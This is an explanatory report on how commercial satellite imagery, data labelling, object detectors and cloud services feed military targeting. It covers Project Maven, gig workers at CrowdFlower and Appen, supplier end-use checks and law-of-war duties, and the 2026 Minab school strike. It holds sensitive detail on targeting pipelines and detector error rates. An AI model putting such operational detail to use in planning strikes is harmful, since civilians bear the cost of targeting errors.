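# Commercial data and cloud services as inputs to military targeting, and the checks their suppliers make

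## How commercial data reaches a strike, and how suppliers can check its use

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, attack it and judge the result. Some of the information it uses comes from companies whose customers are mostly civilian. Farmers, insurers and mapmakers buy satellite images, advertisers buy phone location data, and businesses rent computing from cloud providers. Armed forces buy the same things, either directly or through a chain of other firms. A commercial input is data, software or computing that a firm sells on the open market and that ends up in a military system.

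Military doctrines differ in how they divide targeting into steps. The US version has six phases, from the commander's objectives to combat assessment, according to *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis of the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses several published doctrines into four steps: setting the goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the effect. Force is used only during the mission, but the decision to use it can begin much earlier, and in practice the phases overlap and later ones feed back into earlier ones.

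### From an image to a strike

In this invented example, an army wants to destroy an enemy's truck-mounted air-defence launcher, which is parked in a yard behind a row of houses at the edge of a town.

A satellite photographs the town. It may belong to the attacker's government or to a company, and a company's images can be sharp enough for targeting. In *Rapid Operational GEOINT*, a 2021 brochure for the Pentagon, the US satellite firm Maxar (now Vantor) promised that its enlarged fleet would photograph some areas up to 15 times a day at 30-centimetre resolution. At that resolution, a ten-metre launcher is about thirty pixels long, which is enough to tell it from a bus but perhaps not from another heavy truck. The satellite then sends the image to a ground station. Maxar also offers transportable terminals that receive images in the field, including those from other commercial satellites.

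The raw picture shows a launcher but doesn't locate it precisely enough for a weapon. Software therefore matches the picture to ground points whose coordinates and heights are already on file, a step called georegistration. Maxar says its automated method places nine points in ten within 3 metres of their true position in three dimensions. The equivalent figure for a basic image is more than 5 metres, counting only horizontal error. The difference matters because there are houses next to the yard. The commercial inputs to this step are maps, terrain heights and three-dimensional models of the ground. Maxar also lists geographic information contributed by volunteers among the background data for its field terminals.

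The next step is to find the launcher in the image. Human analysts used to do this by eye, but they fell behind. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to handle more drone video than its analysts could get through, and that the project's core function was object detection. Satellites made the problem worse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by Maxar's chief technology officer that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

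An object detector is a model that finds and names things such as vehicles or aircraft in an image. To train one, people draw boxes around vehicles in thousands of pictures and name what each box holds. Each named box is a label. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes match the human ones. Given a new picture, the detector returns boxes, each with a name and a score for how well the contents match that name. An army can buy the labels, the training images or the finished detector. In C4ISRNET's *Maxar execs discuss US Army simulation, Project Maven* (2023), Maxar executives described writing detection algorithms for Maven, for both ordinary and radar images, in addition to the rapidly delivered imagery the company had supplied to it for years. Two years later, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces intelligence from images and maps, ordered detections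 of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars from Maxar and three partner firms, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NGA taps Maxar commercial tech for AI-driven object detection* (2025).

A detector that sounds accurate can still be wrong most of the times it flags something. Suppose the search area holds 10 launchers and 10,000 lorries, and the detector finds nine of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in 200 for a launcher. It returns 59 boxes marked "launcher", and 50 of them contain lorries. The box around the truck in the yard is therefore a lead that somebody has to check.

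A fusion platform, which is software that combines many data sources in one picture for commanders, can add other records. The best-known one, Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, drew on 179 sources in 2024 at the US command responsible for the Middle East, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has recalled that before such systems his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. For the launcher, the platform might show a radar signal from the same yard two nights earlier, a drone clip, and phones that travel between the yard and a barracks. Phone location can also help direct an attack on a particular person. Blanchard and Bruun cite reports that an Israeli system named "Where's Daddy?" uses it to alert operators when someone they have already chosen as a target reaches a given place.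 Data brokers sell broadly similar location records, which they collect from phone apps.

Cloud computing and general-purpose models enter the process at the same point. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on Maven, lists Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, among the firms whose technology is in the system. A language model can search thousands of detections for patterns over time, or answer an analyst's questions in ordinary English.

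An analyst then checks whether the vehicle is really a launcher, whether it is still there, and who lives in the houses. Old records can cause errors at this stage. When US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, they were reportedly working from an outdated map. A recent commercial image is one of the cheapest ways to catch such an error, so commercial imagery can help rule out targets as well as find them.

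Planning software can then rank the available aircraft and missiles by time to strike, distance and fuel. A military lawyer reviews the target and a commander approves it, but both rely on the file in front of them and may well pass the target if the file is wrong. The pace also matters. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that a US Army corps using Maven Smart System did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its comparison covers staff numbers and performance in exercises, not the rate of wrongly chosen targets.

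The missile flies to the coordinates, usually by satellite navigation. If the defender jams the signal, some weapons can use visual positioning, which compares camera images with a stored map and is another possible use for commercial maps. After the strike, a new image shows whether the launcher was destroyed or the search must begin again. Maxar lists this "battle damage assessment" among the uses of its field terminals, along with target identification and fires, so one supplier's images can help both to find a target and to assess the damage.

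### Decision support and autonomous targeting

The launcher story is an example of decision support, in which software proposes or ranks targets and a person approves the strike. In autonomous targeting, a weapon selects and engages a target without further human action after launch. The US definition, in Pentagon directive 3000.09, covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, uses almost the same test. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the strike follows from sensor readings that match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of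 vehicle. Under this test, a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon even if it contains no AI, but a drone that only navigates by itself does not.

The army could instead put the detector aboard a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, and send it to attack whatever matches the launcher's profile. Nobody would look at the boxes, and any of the 50 lorries could be hit. Blanchard and Bruun call this a direct risk, because a false identification leads to an attack unless something intervenes. With decision support the risk is indirect, because harm follows only if a person believes the false identification and acts on it. It is hard to say how much protection that person gives. People tend to trust automated output over their own judgement, a habit researchers call automation bias, and an officer with a long list and little time can become a passive approver.

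The same equipment can also fall on either side of the line between the two, depending on its setting and the orders of the day. The US Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire on the selected target, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself.

Most known uses of commercial data in targeting are decision support, in which satellite images, phone records or rented computing help people pick targets. The main exception is drones that carry civilian maps and openly available models on board. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) likewise describes military AI as now used mainly before force is used, in planning, targeting and evaluating attacks.

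Rule-making has focused on weapons rather than commercial data. The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires senior approval for some kinds of autonomous weapon. It has no general "human in the loop" requirement, although officials often say it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A House committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, which quotes an analyst calling the proposal a "big change". Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore leave most uses of commercial data unregulated.

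### The attacker's duties under the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies whichever tools an army uses. Its central rule, distinction, allows an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". This timing requirement matters to anyone working from stored data, because a building that was a barracks ten years ago must meet the test today. If there is doubt about a place normally devoted to civilian life, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

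Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when choosing weapons and methods, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats both articles as customary law that binds it anyway.

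For the launcher, this means checking the yard shortly before the strike, since the vehicle can drive away, estimating who is in the houses, and perhaps using a smaller warhead or choosing a different hour. What is feasible depends on time and resources. An army under fire can check less than one planning a strike on a fixed site weeks ahead, so the second has less excuse for relying on old data.

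These duties fall first on the armed force and its members. The ICRC insists that human commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for that judgement, whatever technical tasks they hand to machines. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff warn in a targeting manual, publicised by Aftergood (2016) in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, that failure to exercise "due diligence" in developing targets can have grave strategic consequences. A company that sells images has no such duty to verify the launcher, and normally doesn't know that anyone is looking for it. Criminal law can reach a person who knowingly assists a war crime, but that is a high bar. The company may, however, know who its customer is and what the customer ordered.

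### Contract terms, export control and human rights due diligence

The end user of a product is the person or organization that finally uses it, and the end use is what they do with it. An end-use check is any step a supplier or government takes to identify or limit either one. For suppliers of data and computing, these checks take three forms.

Suppliers can set their own rules through contract terms, such as a licence or usage policy that forbids certain uses or onward sales, and suspend customers who break them. These rules work only to the extent that the supplier can detect breaches and bear the consequences of enforcing them. According to CSIS, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, refused in 2026 to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons in favour of "any lawful use", and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply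 chain risk.

Governments check some sales through export controls, which require a licence to supply certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. The seller must work out whether the rules cover its product and customer. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern items with both civilian and military uses, and many ordinary commercial products fall into a residual class, EAR99, that usually needs no licence.

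Human rights due diligence is a company's ongoing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people linked to its business. The UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights say every company should do this, and some European laws make parts of it compulsory. A sale that is legal under export rules can still fail due diligence, because the test is harm to people.

### Why data is harder to check than hardware

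Investigators can often use wreckage to work out who fired a missile. In Minab, munitions experts examined photographs of the fragments and found them consistent with the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that, as far as outside observers know, only the United States operated in that war. But investigators can't tell from the wreckage which company supplied the image used to get the coordinates. Military hardware can also be traced before a strike, because factories make a countable number of units with serial numbers and each unit crosses a border. Most units also need spare parts, so a seller can eventually put them out of use by cutting off the supply.

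Once a satellite image is sold, the buyer can give an army a copy at no cost and keep the original. Unlike a shipment of physical goods, the transfer does not reduce the buyer's stock or go through a customs inspection.

Satellite companies and data brokers often sell through resellers, which buy images or data and sell them to their own customers. The reseller knows its customer, but the producer may not, and that customer may be buying for someone else. Each contract can require the buyer to impose the same limits on its own customers, but the producer can normally enforce only the contract it signed. The producer's best evidence of how its data will be used is often the order itself. An order for daily pictures of one air-defence site, delivered as fast as possible, should prompt the producer to ask what they are for, though a newspaper or research institute might place the same order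 for good reasons.

Training a detector on the data removes even that trail. When engineers train a detector on labeled pictures, they keep the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it detects. The weights do not contain the pictures as files that an inspector could find or a supplier could recall, and the detector works as before if the army deletes the pictures. Researchers have tests that estimate whether a given picture was in a training set, but the tests require access to the model, which an army at war has no reason to grant.

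Suppliers keep more control when they provide a continuing service. Cloud computing runs on the provider's own machines, and subscribers receive new images through the seller's systems, so cloud providers and image sellers can both close a customer's account. Cloud providers have more difficulty seeing what happens inside an account, because they sell confidentiality along with the computing.

The effect of cutting off an army's access to new commercial images depends on the target. Without other sources, the army may lose track of a mobile launcher within hours, but it can use a bridge's saved coordinates for years. A cut-off can also put civilians at risk, because the army may keep striking from old images with one less way to notice that a barracks has become a school.

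## Labels from gig workers: Project Maven and Appen

Labelling the pictures used to train a detector takes a great deal of repetitive human work. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), the deputy defence secretary's memo that set up the project in April 2017, lists "organize a data-labeling effort" first among the new team's tasks. Some of the people who then did the labelling did not know it was for the Pentagon.

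### How labelling works

The client first decides what the detector has to find. According to the Department of Defense, Maven's first list had 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the war against the Islamic State group. Someone then writes instructions for each class, with example pictures, explaining what belongs in it, how tightly to draw the box around an object, and what to do with cases such as a truck half hidden by a tree. Krystal Kauffman, who did such work on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, recalls in *Done Data Work?* (2026) that a typical task contained 10 to 15 satellite or aerial photographs and paid between 25 and 65 cents. She marked tortoises in the Galapagos Islands and solar panels in American neighbourhoods.

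The training set also needs pictures without the object. Peter Kant, who runs the Virginia labelling firm Enabled Intelligence, gave the example of Russian fighter jets in Axios' *Neurodivergent workers' AI edge* (2024). People check satellite images with and without jets, the model trains on them, and people then check the model's answers. If a labeller misses a jet, training treats it as background and pushes the model towards missing similar jets.

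Labellers disagree, so firms check their work. A firm can include pictures whose correct labels it already knows, give the same picture to several people, or have a senior labeller review the batch. To compare two boxes, engineers usually divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. The launcher from the earlier example is about 30 pixels long and 10 wide in a satellite image. If one person's box sits 6 pixels further along and 3 pixels lower than another's, the boxes share 24 × 7 = 168 pixels and together cover 432, which gives a score of 0.39. A common pass mark is 0.5, so the boxes fail the check even though they are only about two metres apart on the ground.

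Overall accuracy can be high even when every rare object is mislabelled. WTOP's *Melwood and Enabled Intelligence offer geospatial data labeling boot camps* (2024) reports that Enabled Intelligence guarantees 95 per cent accuracy or better. But if a batch of 10,000 vehicles contains 100 launchers and the rest are lorries, a labeller who calls every vehicle a lorry scores 99 per cent, and a detector trained on that batch will never report a launcher. The buyer therefore needs the error rate for each class, especially the rare ones.

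Maven also needed varied images, because a truck looks different from another height or angle, at another resolution or in dense traffic, and the detector has to recognise it in all these conditions. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people had individually labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The first algorithms reached analysts supporting drone missions against Islamic State in early December 2017, just over six months after the project started.

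### Google, CrowdFlower and the staff protest

Google joined Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. In emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Google's defence sales team put the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million for Google over 18 months. It expected the programme's budget to reach $250 million a year. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told uneasy staff that the contract was "only" for $9 million.

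The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had sent raw images to CrowdFlower in October 2017, and that Google's engineers had improved the instructions over the following month as results came in. CrowdFlower, which later renamed itself Figure Eight, split large jobs into tiny tasks for people around the world. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which records a whole district at once so that analysts can follow vehicles across it. According to leaked documents, the finished system was to let an official "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles.

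Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept that the labellers did not know they were working for Google or for the military, and that most of the firm's customers stayed anonymous. A former worker said that workers were usually told the reason for a task, such as helping machines to recognise a product, but not which company would receive the data. The platform had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as the United States, though The Intercept did not establish where the Maven labellers lived.

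Google knew much more. In late October 2017 a team from its cloud business visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the software. The contract terms barred press releases without mutual consent. It is less clear whether CrowdFlower knew the pictures were for the Pentagon when it received them. Pleskow confirmed the firm's role only in September 2018, six months after the press exposed Google's part.

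That exposure led to protests inside Google. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against the contract and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees* reports more than 6,400 signatures. On 1 June 2018 Greene told her staff there would be "no follow-on to Maven" when the contract ended in March 2019.

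Google still worked on Maven for the full 18 months, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts. Maven continued after Google left. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". By May, about a thousand people had signed a letter against this second deal, but management stood by the agreement (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said in the same article that the company had since closed many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise.

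The 2018 protest deprived the Pentagon of one supplier and delayed Google's return by some years. Google's employees could protest because they had found out what the work was for, but the gig workers who drew the boxes had not. Pleskow had heard of no complaints from them, but that doesn't show they would have agreed to the work if they had known.

### Appen and the Somali transcribers

In April 2019 the Australian company Appen bought Figure Eight. In its announcement, Appen (2019) reported having more than a million contractors worldwide. The company began in Sydney in 1996 and sold speech and text data to firms developing voice assistants and translation software. It also worked for the US military. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, found military contracts with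 Appen worth $17 million from 2005 to 2020.

These contracts concerned language, so the label was usually a transcript. A worker listens to a clip and types exactly what is in it, including interruptions. Software learns to turn speech into text from thousands of these paired clips and transcripts. Between 2015 and 2017 Appen supplied language data under three subcontracts, together worth $287,500, for a project called "tactical language interpreter". One of them mentions the Rivet Joint, a US Air Force plane that intercepts communications and locates radars from up to 150 miles away. The Rivet Joint work was worth $145,000, less than 1 per cent of the total the Bureau found.

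Two other contracts specified Somali, a language with too little recorded and transcribed material to train a model well. Under one, Appen sold a database of Somali telephone conversations with transcripts, and the other was an Air Force research project on extracting information from speech. International sanctions made it hard to pay people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya. One of them, whom the Bureau calls Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma, a remote refugee camp in north-west Kenya. At various points between 2015 and 2018 he transcribed news reports, public meetings and snippets of conversation, such as a person saying that security in the city was poor. If he made mistakes, the clip was sent back to him. He and his friends used to ask each other what the recordings were for, and the platform concealed even the project manager's name.

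This mattered for a Somali because US forces have fought in Somalia since at least 2007, and the monitoring group Airwars estimates that they have killed between 93 and 170 civilians there.

But the Bureau did not show that Ismail worked for the US military. It could not tie his tasks to any defence contract, and found no sign that the Somali contracts were connected to the Rivet Joint. It also could not find out whether the plane's software used Appen's data on intercepted speech, or whether the Air Force used the data only to test a new capability or train crews. Most of the military units that received its freedom of information requests did not answer or said they had no relevant records, and one returned 720 pages, all blacked out. Appen did not respond to questions.

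The Bureau wrote in its headline that gig workers have been helping the military, but in the article it wrote only that they may have been. Kauffman writes that such workers contributed to surveillance of Palestine and Venezuela, but the Bureau reported only that Rivet Joints had flown near both, years after the Appen subcontract for the plane.

The contracts and the secrecy around them are better established. All nine former Appen managers the Bureau interviewed said the company closely guarded the details of its military projects. One, who managed Somali teams, knew that some of his clients were military but did not always know what they wanted the data for. On one project he felt "like I was part of a war somewhere" and could get no further answers.

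### Who labels for the US government now

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the image side of Maven in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2024 NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling contract to date, which would serve Maven among other programmes. Enabled Intelligence, a company that opened in 2020, won the contract a year later. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) describes a three-year base period and a four-year option. The contract's $708 million value is a ceiling on what agencies may order, so actual spending could be much lower.

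Enabled Intelligence labels everything in-house instead of sending the work abroad, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. It beat larger rivals, including Scale AI, which had worked on Maven for four years. Enabled Intelligence then doubled its workforce twice between late October and early November 2025. Graduates of its training course can apply for top-secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *Enabled Intelligence Plans to Hire and Train 100 Neurodiverse AI Data Analysts* (2024). Scale AI had also moved towards local staff. Its St Louis centre hired more than 200 people and produced 100 million map and image labels for the Pentagon, by the company's own count in *Scale STL*.

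For classified and sensitive images, vetted employees have largely replaced anonymous crowds. Human labour is also becoming a smaller part of the process. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reported that Enabled Intelligence had hired the AI company Seekr to build software agents that speed up labelling and quality checks. The two companies promise to keep the 95 per cent standard. But if agents do more of both jobs, the same blind spot could affect a label and its check, so people still need to examine a sample independently.

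Outside classified work, it is less clear whether crowd labels are used. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that NGA also buys finished detections from Maxar, now Vantor, and that Enabled Intelligence validates the models under that order. Validation can measure a model's performance without identifying who labelled its training images. Vantor is also a partner in Sequoia, and it owned GeoHIVE, the platform for which Kauffman marked satellite pictures. This does not show that crowd labels reach NGA, but an agency that wants to exclude them would have to ask its suppliers how they trained their models. Other governments' suppliers have used crowds more recently. In 2024 the Bureau found gig workers in East Africa and South Asia unknowingly building AI systems used to suppress dissent in Russia, according to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*.

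### What a labelling firm owes its workers

A labelling firm knows who pays it, which classes the client wants labelled and what the pictures or recordings contain. It can ask what the data is for and whether the client will pass it on. It can't trace how the data is used once a model has been trained on it, and if it sells ready-made datasets from a catalogue, a military may buy one years after the labelling is finished. A client may also be an intermediary, as Google was for the Pentagon, so the firm needs answers that cover the end user as well as the client.

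Workers sometimes guess what their labels are for. When Kauffman had been with GeoHIVE for several years, the instructions changed from looking for wildlife to looking for border crossings, with footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert as examples. She did a few sets, suspected that someone would use the marks to catch people, and stopped. She looked up GeoHIVE's owner only after stopping, and found that it held defence and homeland security contracts. She never learnt who had ordered the border-crossing work, and accepts that the project may have been a good one.

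Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers "absolutely should have the right to know what they are working on". Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, wants companies to disclose both the client and the purpose, because workers blame themselves when they learn afterwards that their work put others in danger. Kauffman proposes a smaller change. Platforms already sort workers by details such as which phone they own, so she suggests adding a box that workers could tick to be excluded from weapons and surveillance projects.

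Clients have good reasons for some secrecy. An enemy who saw the list of classes would learn what the detector looks for, and so what it may miss. If a task were openly described as military, saboteurs would know where to sign up, and Allen warned in 2017 that attackers could "poison" training data. A Somali refugee known to work for US forces might face reprisals at home. Concern for a company's reputation is a weaker motive, and gives labellers no reason to accept not being told what their work is for. In emails at Google, Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist of its cloud business, worried that the media would accuse the company of secretly building AI weapons, and urged colleagues to protect its "very positive images".

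The security arguments justify withholding the class list, the location and often the client's name, but not the fact that a job is for a military or intelligence customer. A firm could tell workers this before they accept, let them refuse without penalty, and keep any job for which even this is too revealing with vetted staff, as NGA does. The category would be crude, since Sequoia covers wildfire damage as well as aircraft, but workers could ask for details. Firms would also have to loosen their confidentiality rules. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, quotes Appen terms that forbid workers to discuss confidential information in outside groups, which makes it hard for them to compare suspicions.

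A right to refuse helps workers less when they have few other ways to earn. Ismail remembered the pay as good, and he might have taken the work even if he had been told it was for the military. Refusals would also rarely stop a project, since a platform with a million contractors can find someone else to draw the boxes. Disclosure would let workers avoid taking part in something they object to, but limits on the use of the finished detector have to come from the companies that deal with the military directly.

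## Maven Smart System and the strike on the Minab school

After Google left Project Maven, Palantir became the Pentagon's main partner on it and built Maven Smart System, the data-fusion platform that US forces used to plan strikes on Iran in 2026. On the first morning of that war, a missile strike killed more than a hundred children at a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US investigators provisionally concluded that their own forces were responsible. Palantir knew who its customer was and what the software was for, but the mistake began with an old entry in a military database.

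### What the platform combines

The name Maven covers both NGA Maven, an image-analysis tool, and a separate fusion platform, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). In the Iran war, the platform drew on radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It can also take in social media posts and readiness reports from friendly units. Some of the satellite images are commercial, since Maxar has supplied Maven for years.

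Object detectors search the live satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user who clicks on a box can compare the aircraft and missiles within reach, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a conference in March that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with staff moving detections between them by hand.

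Maven's detections are often wrong. Air Force Times puts its overall accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy falls below 30 per cent. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so newer detectors may do better.

The system also uses commercial computing technology from Amazon and Microsoft. The most detailed public description of the platform, from CSIS, does not name the cloud provider that hosts it, so it is hard to judge what a cloud company could see or switch off. The Pentagon also wants to depend less on such companies. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres and was asking Congress to fund government-owned ones (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use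 Maven Smart System*). He also said that the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

The comparison of a 20-person Army targeting cell with the 2,000 people who did the work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq comes from exercises the 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. The 2003 cell handled time-critical targets, which have to be hit before they move or disappear, so the comparison has little bearing on a fixed building that planners put on a list long before a war.

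In May 2025 the head of NGA said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. For a cell of 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system.

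### How a school stayed on the target list

In 2013 the building stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force separate from the regular army. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. They also show that watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the dividing wall to 2015 and found a play area on Google Earth by 2017. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

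Some pupils were children of Guard officers on the base and others were local, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The children were civilians regardless of their parents' jobs.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has an identification number and an agency responsible for updating its record. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Specialists add buildings years in advance. An entry may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike, a former senior defence official said in a Guardian report republished by Reader Supported News as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran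 for Deadly School Strike*.

The DIA's code for the Minab building still marked it as a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command (Centcom), the US headquarters for the Middle East. Anonymous officials disagree on the details. One told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The DIA had also not made Iran's navy a priority, because it had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

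One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the target database, The Decoder reports, citing the Los Angeles Times. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but no one corrected the entry. Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against NGA's images. Officers at Centcom instead created the coordinates from the old data.

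Reviewers had later chances to catch the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally look at planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But a reviewer who sees only the newest picture has little reason to notice that a wall is new. US procedure also has an optional step, target vetting, that tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Centcom used it.

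### The strike and the death toll

On 28 February bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the school phoned parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was hit at around 10:45. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, recalled that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile struck. He heard two more blasts within ten seconds. Just Security describes a longer sequence, in which the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first strike and the second strike hit that room. The difference matters because a gap of several minutes would have given the attackers a chance to look again before more missiles landed.

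The missiles seem to have hit what they were aimed at. In the days after the attack, The New York Times ordered a new image from Planet Labs, a commercial satellite firm, which showed precise hits on the school and at least six Guard buildings, according to the Times article carried by TribLive. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called the strikes "picture perfect". Commercial images helped outsiders check what had happened, at least until suppliers restricted pictures of the region.

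Counts of the dead differ. The Associated Press reports that Airwars identified 157 people, of whom 123 were children, none older than 13, and 34 were adults, including 26 who worked at the school. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media first reported about 150 deaths and soon afterwards 168. In March, the Washington Post cited state media for at least 175 deaths, and Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165 civilians. A later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen), cites state media for 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. The Airwars count is the firmest because it rests on identified people, although researchers working from open sources, without access to the town, may have missed some.

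### Warnings passed over

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had approved the strikes on Iran despite seeing warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as repeated alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence. Analysts had not managed to update everything before the attack began.

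This account rests on three anonymous sources, and neither article identifies the platform as Maven Smart System. The alerts concerned the age of the intelligence, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone told commanders this building was a school.

That distinction affects who might be liable. Just Security argued in the spring, before the CNN report, that commanders were unlikely to face war crimes charges unless someone had specifically warned them that the target was misclassified. A general warning about old records probably would not meet that standard, but it strengthens the case that commanders failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, which breaches the law of war even without intent. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already said that the attack could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

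Staff cuts had also weakened the checks. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Trump administration in 2025 ended a Pentagon programme that called for mapping where civilians were and studying the risks more closely before attacks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut the office that had been updating the no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bryant, who worked there, said that people in the Pentagon knew the list was out of date.

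### An inquiry without a published report

The preliminary finding that the United States was responsible became public on 11 March, and a formal investigation followed. A general from outside Centcom submitted a report in April. Cohen reports that Centcom still had it in July and had not asked the DIA for the full review of the evidence that almost always follows a notable strike. One US official said that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years.

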